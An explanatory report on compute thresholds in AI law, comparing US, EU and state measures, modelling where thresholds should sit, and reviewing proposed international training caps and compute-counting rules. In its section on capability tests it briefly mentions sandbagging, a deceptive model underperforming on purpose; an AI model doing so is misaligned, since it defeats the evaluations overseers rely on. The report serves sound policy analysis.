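# Judging whether an AI training-compute threshold is set at the right level

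## What compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that a law uses to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models to regulate. A developer that trains a model with more than that amount takes on extra duties, such as reporting the model to a government, testing it for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. Governments began writing these thresholds into law in 2023, and most chose either 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. Legislators wanted to single out the few models that might help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks without human help or operate outside their developer's control. Whether either number suits that purpose is an open question. Answering it requires some knowledge of which operations are counted, what duties each law imposes above the threshold and how officials chose the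 number.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A similar-looking unit, FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and chip performance to the car's speed. Policy writing often confuses the two units. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines "FLOPs" as operations per second, although the laws it covers all count total operations.

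For most language models a short formula gives the total. A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training the model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustment costs roughly twice as much again, or 4 FLOP, because the program has to trace how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate result. With N parameters and D training tokens, the sum is:

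training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

By this formula, training a model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion) takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold of 10^25. Training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model over that threshold. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take about eleven times the original compute, for example by training a model 3.3 times as large on 3.3 times as much text. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the same formula, which is between the two thresholds.

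Hardware speed does not affect the count. Ten thousand chips, each doing useful work at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, would finish the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run in about 26 days. Half as many chips would take about 52 days to perform the same number of operations.

The formula holds for "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. The formula also leaves out some of the compute needed to handle very long passages, and it covers a single training run. The laws differ on which other stages of training a developer has to add.

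### Why legislators chose compute

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers have found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, falls along a smooth curve as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. These curves are known as scaling laws. Practical abilities have improved as loss has fallen, but much less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, which scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, where scores rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Developers have acted on the general pattern, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

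One reason for a law to refer to compute rather than directly to capability is that compute can be known before training. A developer can calculate it after settling on N and D. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and the result then depends on which tests the evaluators choose and how hard they try to bring out those abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that compute is objective, that outsiders can verify it after training, and that frontier runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without naming them.

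California's legislature wrote the same preferences into its frontier AI law, SB 53. When a state agency reviews the law's definitions each year, it has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can check it. These criteria concern how easy the threshold is to administer rather than how closely it tracks danger, where the case for compute is weaker. Even *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which favours thresholds, concedes that training compute does not track every risk and is an imprecise indicator of harm. The article recommends using compute as an easy initial filter to select models for closer examination, not to determine whether they are dangerous.

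### The laws and what they trigger

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the first threshold. It required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

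The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider may rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not present such risks despite the compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's and New York's laws contain no explicit power of that kind, as Sexton (2026) points out in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way.

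California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which combined compute with cost. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill set a cost test of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing and a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning (further training) a model it already covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later modifications.

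SB 53 has two tiers, and only the lower one depends on compute alone. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), any developer above 10^26 must publish a short report with each new model, including facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

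Assembly amendments first set the bill's revenue figure at $100 million to spare start-ups. It later rose to $500 million, which a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025) lists among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The 10^26 figure stayed in the enacted law and became disputed in 2026.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. It also uses a threshold of 10^26, and it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, and by October the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed all three states' laws as enacted. According to CSIS, Illinois makes developers bring in third-party evaluators, a requirement that California and New York removed from their bills before they were signed.

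| Measure | Compute threshold | Additional test of size | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None; the Commission can designate smaller models | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue, for large developers | Enacted |
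| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, for the two upper tiers | Before Congress, since revised |

### The federal proposals

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by 4 December 2026, but several proposals were circulating. The earliest of the year's main proposals was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, compares the draft's definitions with those of California, New York and Illinois. The draft kept the 10^26 threshold. Its main difference was that a company needed revenue above $50 million to count even as an ordinary "frontier developer". A company with billions from investors but no revenue could therefore have trained a model of any size without taking on any duties under the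 draft.

The FRONTIER Act would close that gap. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The Democrat Lori Trahan is among the cosponsors. The bill's lowest tier has no revenue floor, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that transparency and incident-reporting duties would apply from the day a developer crosses the compute threshold.

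Above that tier, the bill also considers revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, and must publish a risk framework and pay for an independent audit. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and a licensed outside body must continually assess its work. The essay puts about five companies in this group.

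The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) misprints the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations, which read literally is 260. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the intended figure, 10^26.

Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act, and there are now two more bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as giving a new regulator in the Commerce Department a system of evaluations and giving the government the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take effect after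 18 months.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announces the SAFE AI Act and promises rules for "frontier models", but gives no compute figure. How the drafters define "frontier", whether in FLOP or otherwise, will determine much of the bill's reach.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

GPT-4 is the best reference point for both thresholds because it was the leading model when officials were drafting the first ones. OpenAI released it in March 2023 but never published its training compute. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records of such figures, estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The executive order's threshold was around five times that estimate, a level meant for the next generation of models, while the European threshold was about half the estimate and so covered the generation already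 on sale.

In questions and answers on the December 2023 political agreement, the European Commission said that the 10^25 FLOP threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, namely GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above it well enough. The Act's recitals describe training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and say the threshold is expected to change with the technology. These are reasons to watch the largest models, but they do not include an estimate of how much more dangerous a model becomes at 10^25 FLOP than at half that amount. The Act's official impact assessment could not supply one either, because it dates from April 2021, before general-purpose models were added to the text.

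There is less explanation for the 10^26 threshold. The executive order gives no reason for the number, and neither do the sixteen findings that open SB 53. The findings do describe the threshold's purpose, which is to follow the "very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. One finding is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need a separate law. So the legislature did not treat 10^26 as the point where danger begins.

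The American texts use the same threshold, 10^26, because they took it from the same source. CSIS traces the high thresholds in US bills to Executive Order 14110, and the number passed from there into SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the federal drafts. Its repeated use is good evidence that legislators found it convenient and that companies could accept it, but it should not count as several independent judgements that the number is correct.

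A model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would have set the threshold for its "medium-concern" tier at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American figure. The blogger thezvi thought this was too low in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill.

Setting a threshold by its distance from the frontier is defensible when nobody can say where serious danger starts. The newest and largest models are the most likely to have abilities that no one has seen before, and scrutinising them can give people time to prepare defences before those abilities spread to cheaper models. But a threshold set this way becomes outdated as the frontier moves. According to Epoch AI figures that Sexton cites, at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and only a handful had passed 10^26.

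The laws also differ on what should guide changes to the threshold. California's annual review must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have the regulator set the threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, although the regulator could only raise it. A small, cheap model that turned out to be dangerous would meet the FRONTIER Act's criterion but not California's.

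### Reporting, safeguards and prohibition

A threshold can trigger very different consequences, and the same number may suit one and not another.

The mildest requirement that thresholds trigger is a duty to report. Executive Order 14110 required little more, and the same is true of the lowest tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The developer tells the government or the public that a model exists, supplies some facts about it and gives notice if something goes wrong. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer only has to do some paperwork.

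Under the EU AI Act, once a model passes 10^25 FLOP, its provider must test it, reduce its risks and secure it, which takes staff and time. The American laws require reporting from developers above a compute threshold, but largely reserve duties comparable to the EU's for those that also have high revenue. In California, for example, a developer with a model far above 10^26 FLOP and revenue of $400 million must provide a transparency report and incident notices, but not a risk framework.

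The most drastic use of a compute threshold is to ban training above it, as supporters of an international halt to AI development have proposed. None of the measures in the table sets such a cap. A developer may train a model of any size if it meets the resulting duties. The MONITOR Act's licence would apply to release, after training. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap. Hashim and colleagues quote a provision under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is one such input, so the agency could use this power to cap it.

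## What it means for a threshold to be at the right level

Debates about whether a compute threshold is "right" often mix three claims that need different evidence. The boldest is that risk jumps at the threshold, so that a model just above it is far more dangerous than one just below. A more modest claim is that risk starts to rise faster beyond the threshold, although models just above and just below it differ little. The most modest is that risk rises smoothly with compute, and the threshold is a convenient point for a regulator to start examining models. In policy writing, "inflection point" can mean either the jump or the start of the faster rise.

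### What each claim predicts

Suppose that risk jumped at 10^26 FLOP. Models trained with 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would then perform very differently on tests of dangerous capabilities, although the second used only 22% more compute. Dangerous models well below 10^26 FLOP, or harmless ones well above it, would be strong evidence against such a jump. The threshold's exact value would also matter a great deal, since a threshold set at twice the compute where risk jumped would miss models that were already dangerous.

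If risk merely rose faster beyond 10^26, those two models would be about equally dangerous. The change would show only over a wider range of compute, for example if going from 10^26 to 10^27 added more risk than going from 10^25 to 10^26. Testing this requires measurements across a wide range of compute. It also requires choosing a scale, because each tenfold increase in compute can add more risk than the last even while each extra FLOP adds less.

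If risk rose smoothly with compute, it would not jump at 10^26 or at any other point. A regulator would expect some dangerous models below the threshold and many harmless ones above it. Finding either would not refute the claim, so the claim is easy to defend but hard to test. To call such a threshold too high or too low, one has to say how much risk justifies how much scrutiny.

Supporters of thresholds do not always make clear whether their case relies on risk jumping at the threshold or only on risk tending to rise with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes performance as rising with compute "with occasional surprising leaps", but does not place a leap at any legal threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe the threshold as the value at which models "start to pose these risks". That wording suggests a jump, but the rest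 of their argument requires only that more compute means more risk on average. Experiments are needed to determine whether dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly.

### When scrutiny is worth its cost

A threshold can be well placed on a smooth curve. Let p(C) be the chance that a model trained with compute C has a dangerous capability. Let k be the cost of scrutinising one model, including the developer's work, the regulator's time and any delay to a useful product. Let h be the harm that scrutiny would avert, on average, if the model did turn out to be dangerous. Scrutiny averts p(C) × h in expected harm, so it is worth its cost when:

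p(C) > k/h

If p rises with compute, the right threshold is the amount of compute C at which p(C) equals k/h. p does not have to jump or bend there.

Here is an illustrative example, with numbers that come from no study. Suppose that p follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, against the base-10 logarithm of compute:

p(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (log10 C − 27)))

The midpoint of 27 means that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP has an even chance of being dangerous. The slope of 3 means that the odds of danger rise about twentyfold with every tenfold increase in compute. On this curve the chance is 0.25% at 10^25 FLOP and 4.7% at 10^26. Setting p(C) equal to k/h and solving for compute gives:

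log10 C = 27 + ln((k/h) / (1 − k/h)) / 3

If scrutiny costs $5 million and would avert $500 million in harm from a dangerous model, k/h is 1%. The natural logarithm of 0.01/0.99 is about −4.6, a third of that is −1.53, and the right threshold is 10^25.47, or about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If scrutiny costs $50 million for the same benefit, k/h is 10% and the right threshold rises to about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the risk curve is the same.

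The table adds two more cost ratios and a second curve with the same midpoint but a slope of 30. That curve is almost a step, because the chance of danger rises from about 0.01% at 5 × 10^26 FLOP to about 99.99% at 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

| k/h | Right threshold, gradual curve | Right threshold, near-jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0 × 10^24 | 5.9 × 10^26 |
| 1% | 2.9 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^26 |
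| 50% | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^27 |

With a near-jump, cheap and costly duties should start at almost the same point, and it would make sense to speak of one correct number. On the gradual curve, their starting points differ by a factor of 200. The gradual curve's steepest point does not determine where a duty should begin, and its location changes with the axis used for compute. It is at 10^27 FLOP on a logarithmic axis and at about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP on an ordinary one.

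Light and heavy duties call for different thresholds even when everyone agrees about the risk, so a law with several tiers should set each threshold by the cost and averted harm that the tier adds. Suppose a reporting duty costs $1 million per model and averts $100 million in harm if the model is dangerous, while reporting plus full testing costs $50 million and averts $590 million. Reporting's ratio of cost to averted harm is 1%, so it should begin at 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Testing adds $49 million in cost and $490 million in averted harm, a ratio of 10%, so it should begin only at 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

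The existing laws do not follow this pattern. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the EU AI Act combines a lower threshold than the American executive order with more extensive requirements. The Act differs from California's law in a similar way. On the example curve, a threshold of 10^25 is right if scrutiny averts about 400 times its cost when a model is dangerous, and 10^26 is right if it averts about 21 times its cost. European legislators may have expected danger earlier or put a higher value on avoiding it. Testing may also avert so much more harm than reporting that it averts more relative to its cost, even though it costs more. If none of these is true, at least one of the two thresholds is at the wrong level.

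Under this condition, a threshold can be at the right level even if it covers some harmless models and misses some harmful ones. At a ratio of 1%, for example, 99 out of 100 models right at the threshold are harmless, but scrutinising all of them is still worthwhile.

### Compute as an initial filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of danger, because compute only loosely predicts loss, loss only loosely predicts capabilities, and capabilities only loosely predict risk. Risk also depends on things that no developer controls, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can withstand an attack. They would therefore use compute only as an initial filter. Evaluators would then test the models above the threshold, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions, such as protecting a model's weights against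 theft, could apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, if the developer may drop them once tests find the model safe.

Other regulators already use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before starting a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act likewise requires systemic risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, because a platform that large warrants scrutiny whether or not it is harmful.

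The alternative is to test every model. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article from the AI news site Transformer, warns that this would mean thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost many start-ups could not bear. On the example curve, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP has about a 0.0006% chance of being dangerous, so a $5 million test would avert about $3,000 in expected harm.

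Heim and Koessler's rule that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds follows directly from the formula. Their argument also depends on two conditions in the formula. First, someone must test the selected models and act on the results. Otherwise h is zero and no threshold is useful. Second, p must be low below the threshold, because models there are not examined at all. Heim and Koessler consider such models highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm, but someone has to keep checking whether that is true.

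The cost of scrutiny is also a heavier burden for developers with smaller training budgets. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. A $5 million evaluation would add 71% to the compute cost of the smaller run and 7% to that of the larger one. If the extra cost led a smaller developer to abandon a useful model, k would have to include the value of that model, which is an argument for a higher threshold.

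A regulator that can examine only a fixed number of models doesn't need to estimate p. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, recommends using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. A regulator with the staff to examine 15 models should choose the 15 most likely to be dangerous. If danger rises with compute, those are the 15 that took the most compute to train, whatever the shape of the curve.

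By the middle of 2025, neither main threshold met that standard. On Epoch AI's count, 10^25 FLOP covered too many models and 10^26 too few, so the right number lay between them. One weakness of this approach is that ranking models by compute does not show whether the sixteenth is safe. Erben and colleagues also warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers gain more from methods other than the first stage of training, which makes the ranking less reliable.

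### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A rule could depend on training compute, capability, or risk. A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving usable instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. US aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

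Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best of the three in principle and the least usable at present. AI has little history of accidents from which to estimate probabilities. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the information needed to estimate risk. A developer that may proceed only if its risk estimate is low also has a reason to produce a low estimate.

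Capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates, but they also have faults. According to Heim and Koessler, small changes in a question's wording can change the result, and a failed attempt does not prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model could do this itself, which researchers call sandbagging.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using the three together. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and at what level of ability the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which guides decisions about training and release. Compute only determines which models enter the process. Koessler and colleagues insist that it should not set the conditions under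 which a risky activity may go ahead.

The formula supports them, within limits. Suppose that blocking a dangerous model averts $500 million in harm, that blocking any model costs society $250 million in lost benefits, and that a reliable test costs $5 million. At 10^26 FLOP, where the example curve gives a 4.7% chance of danger, blocking every model would lose an average of $226 million per model, while testing first and blocking only the dangerous ones would gain about $7 million. At 10^27 FLOP, blocking every model would break even, and testing first would gain $120 million per model.

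At 10^28 FLOP the chance of danger is 95%, and the advantage of testing nearly disappears. If the tests miss more than about 3% of dangerous models, blocking every model works better. So the argument against deciding by compute depends on tests that work and come in time.

Advocates of a halt to AI development dispute that capability tests can serve as a second stage after a compute threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal kinds of failure nobody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt, objects to the timing of the tests. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that its researchers would prefer to limit capabilities, but that these become known only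 after training, when a dangerous system may be impossible to contain. If they are right about the systems they fear, there is no second stage, and the decision has to rest on compute alone.

### When p and h are poorly known

Nobody has measured p(C) or h. If the midpoint of the example curve is wrong by a factor of ten, every threshold calculated from it is wrong by the same factor, which is also the gap between the European and American thresholds.

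A decision-maker who is unsure of the midpoint can still average over the possibilities. Suppose that it is equally likely to be 10^26, 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP. At low levels of compute, most of the average probability of danger then comes from the possibility that the midpoint is 10^26. For a duty with a cost ratio of 1%, the right threshold falls from 2.9 × 10^25 to about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For a ratio of 10%, it falls from 1.9 × 10^26 to about 4.8 × 10^25. But for a measure so costly that it is worthwhile only when a model has at least an 80% chance of being dangerous, the threshold rises from 2.9 × 10^27 to about 8.8 × 10^27. Uncertainty about where danger begins is therefore a reason to start inexpensive scrutiny at lower levels of compute and to reserve measures that cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent for higher levels.

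Uncertainty about h is harder to handle. Suppose that scrutiny costs $10 million and, if the model is dangerous, has a 90% chance of averting $100 million in harm and a 10% chance of averting $10 billion. The likelier figure gives a ratio of cost to averted harm of 10% and a threshold of 1.9 × 10^26. The average, $1.09 billion, gives a ratio of 0.9% and a threshold of about 2.7 × 10^25. Nearly the whole change comes from one unlikely scenario, and evidence is thinnest for extreme scenarios.

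Even industries with long safety records disagree about how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. There is no reason to expect AI regulators to agree more closely.

The formula leaves out one benefit of scrutiny: by testing a model, the regulator also learns something about the next one. The Transformer article relies on this benefit when it proposes setting the threshold just above the models already known to be safe, testing everything larger, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. That information is a reason to start testing at a lower level of compute than p × h alone would justify, but it does not justify a burdensome duty that produces no information.

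### Proposed international limits on training

Several proposed international agreements would ban training above a given amount of compute, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The strictest is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap that would start at 10^27 FLOP, with reporting from 10^25.

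*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these limits with two others. One is from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The other is from the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote.

| Proposal | Ban above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | None listed |
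| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The 10^25 entry is less firm than it looks, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of an "initial ceiling" from existing regulatory proposals. In their account, crossing it would trigger "higher scrutiny" rather than a ban.

The proposed limits differ partly because they have different purposes. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used to train a model when he proposed it, is meant to prevent AI from improving itself into a runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute cap is a blunt tool, and that unless it is "quite low" it probably would not stop human-level general AI from causing serious harm. He would address that danger through liability and licensing. Under the proposal in the essay's *Appendixes*, a developer of a system that is highly autonomous, general and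 intelligent would need official approval of its safety plan before training, even below the cap. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can take over AI research.

The proposals also differ in how they deal with ignorance. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. Its researchers do not think today's frontier models are dangerous in the sense that concerns them, but they chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute used for models near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The researchers also expect an agreement to take one or two years to come into effect, while better methods make it possible to achieve more with each FLOP. Even so, they call 10^24 a gamble, because nobody knows whether that is enough to train a superintelligence.

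The right level also depends on views about cost and harm. If the example curve described the danger these authors have in mind, a ban at 10^27 FLOP would be worthwhile if the harm it averted when a model was dangerous was twice the ban's cost. For a ban at 10^24, the harm averted would have to be about 8,000 times the cost. Someone who takes human extinction seriously can easily judge the harm to be that large, and Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. People who think extinction is far-fetched will mainly see the useful models that a ban at 10^24 would prevent.

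Higher limits, however, are easier to enforce, because larger training runs need more chips and large clusters are easier to detect. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days, and 100,000 chips would need almost four months to perform 10^27. Koopmanschap and Barten find that investigators could detect most unconcealed facilities with about 10,000 such chips, mainly by their cooling equipment in satellite images. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or hotel. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, although MIRI admits that clusters of that size probably cannot be monitored reliably.

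## What training compute counts and what it leaves out

A test of a threshold is only as accurate as the compute figures it uses. To tell whether a threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers a dangerous model, someone has to know whether the model's training compute exceeds that number. The answer depends on which operations the law counts and how accurately anyone can count them. Developers know their own totals fairly well, but many do not publish them, and outsiders' estimates can be off by a factor of three, ten or more. Even an exact total is an incomplete measure of capability, because a model can become much more capable while its total barely changes.

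### The stages of training

The formula 6 × N × D covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of the training text may be synthetic data, which is text written by a model, with the poor samples removed by the developer. A developer may also start from the weights of an existing base model, or train on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model (distillation).

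Much of the compute used to develop AI models goes to work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the final training runs of released models with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These figures are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because failed jobs and idle time mean that chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in experiments.

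There is a reasonable case for leaving experiments out of the count. A failed run adds nothing to the finished model's weights, and a successful experiment can improve many later models, so a law that counted its compute would have to divide that compute among them. The drawback is that two models with the same compute total may have required very different amounts of research.

### Two sets of counting rules

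California's SB 53, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines what counts in one sentence. It includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reads this as a cumulative total. The sentence does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or abandoned runs.

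The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act are much more detailed. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it must count any compute that directly updates the parameters. If the provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must also count the compute used to generate that data, including samples it discarded. If a model is built from existing weights, the compute that went into those weights counts too.

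The guidelines exclude several other items:

- publicly accessible synthetic data, which a developer may be unable to tell apart from other public text;
- safety tests and other purely diagnostic work;
- experiments that help only through what the researchers learn from them;
- the training of a teacher model, or of the auxiliary models that score answers in reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations whose only purpose is to save memory.

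Compute used to update a model after release also counts, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pretraining run as work on the same model. Suppose a provider pretrains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then releases three updates, each using another 1.2 × 10^24. The third update brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, and the model crosses the European threshold, perhaps a year after it went on sale.

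### One model with two totals

A hypothetical model shows how far the two rules can diverge. It has 250 billion active parameters and is pretrained on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 20 trillion generated by a larger in-house model with 500 billion active parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because the model only runs forwards, so generating all 20 trillion took 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

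| Work | FLOP | Named in SB 53 | Counted by the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic data | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Training the model that wrote it | 6.0 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Failed experiments | 4.0 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Total | 20.8 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 10.8 × 10^25 |

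If SB 53 covers only the work it names, the model is 12% below California's threshold. By the Commission's method, it would be 8% above it. California could also interpret the "original training run" to include making the data for it, and the law would then cover the model. The choice makes no difference in Europe, since both totals are far above 10^25. But a model trained with a tenth of the compute, with the same mix of work, would have totals of 8.8 × 10^24 and 1.08 × 10^25, so the compute used to make synthetic data would determine whether the European duties applied.

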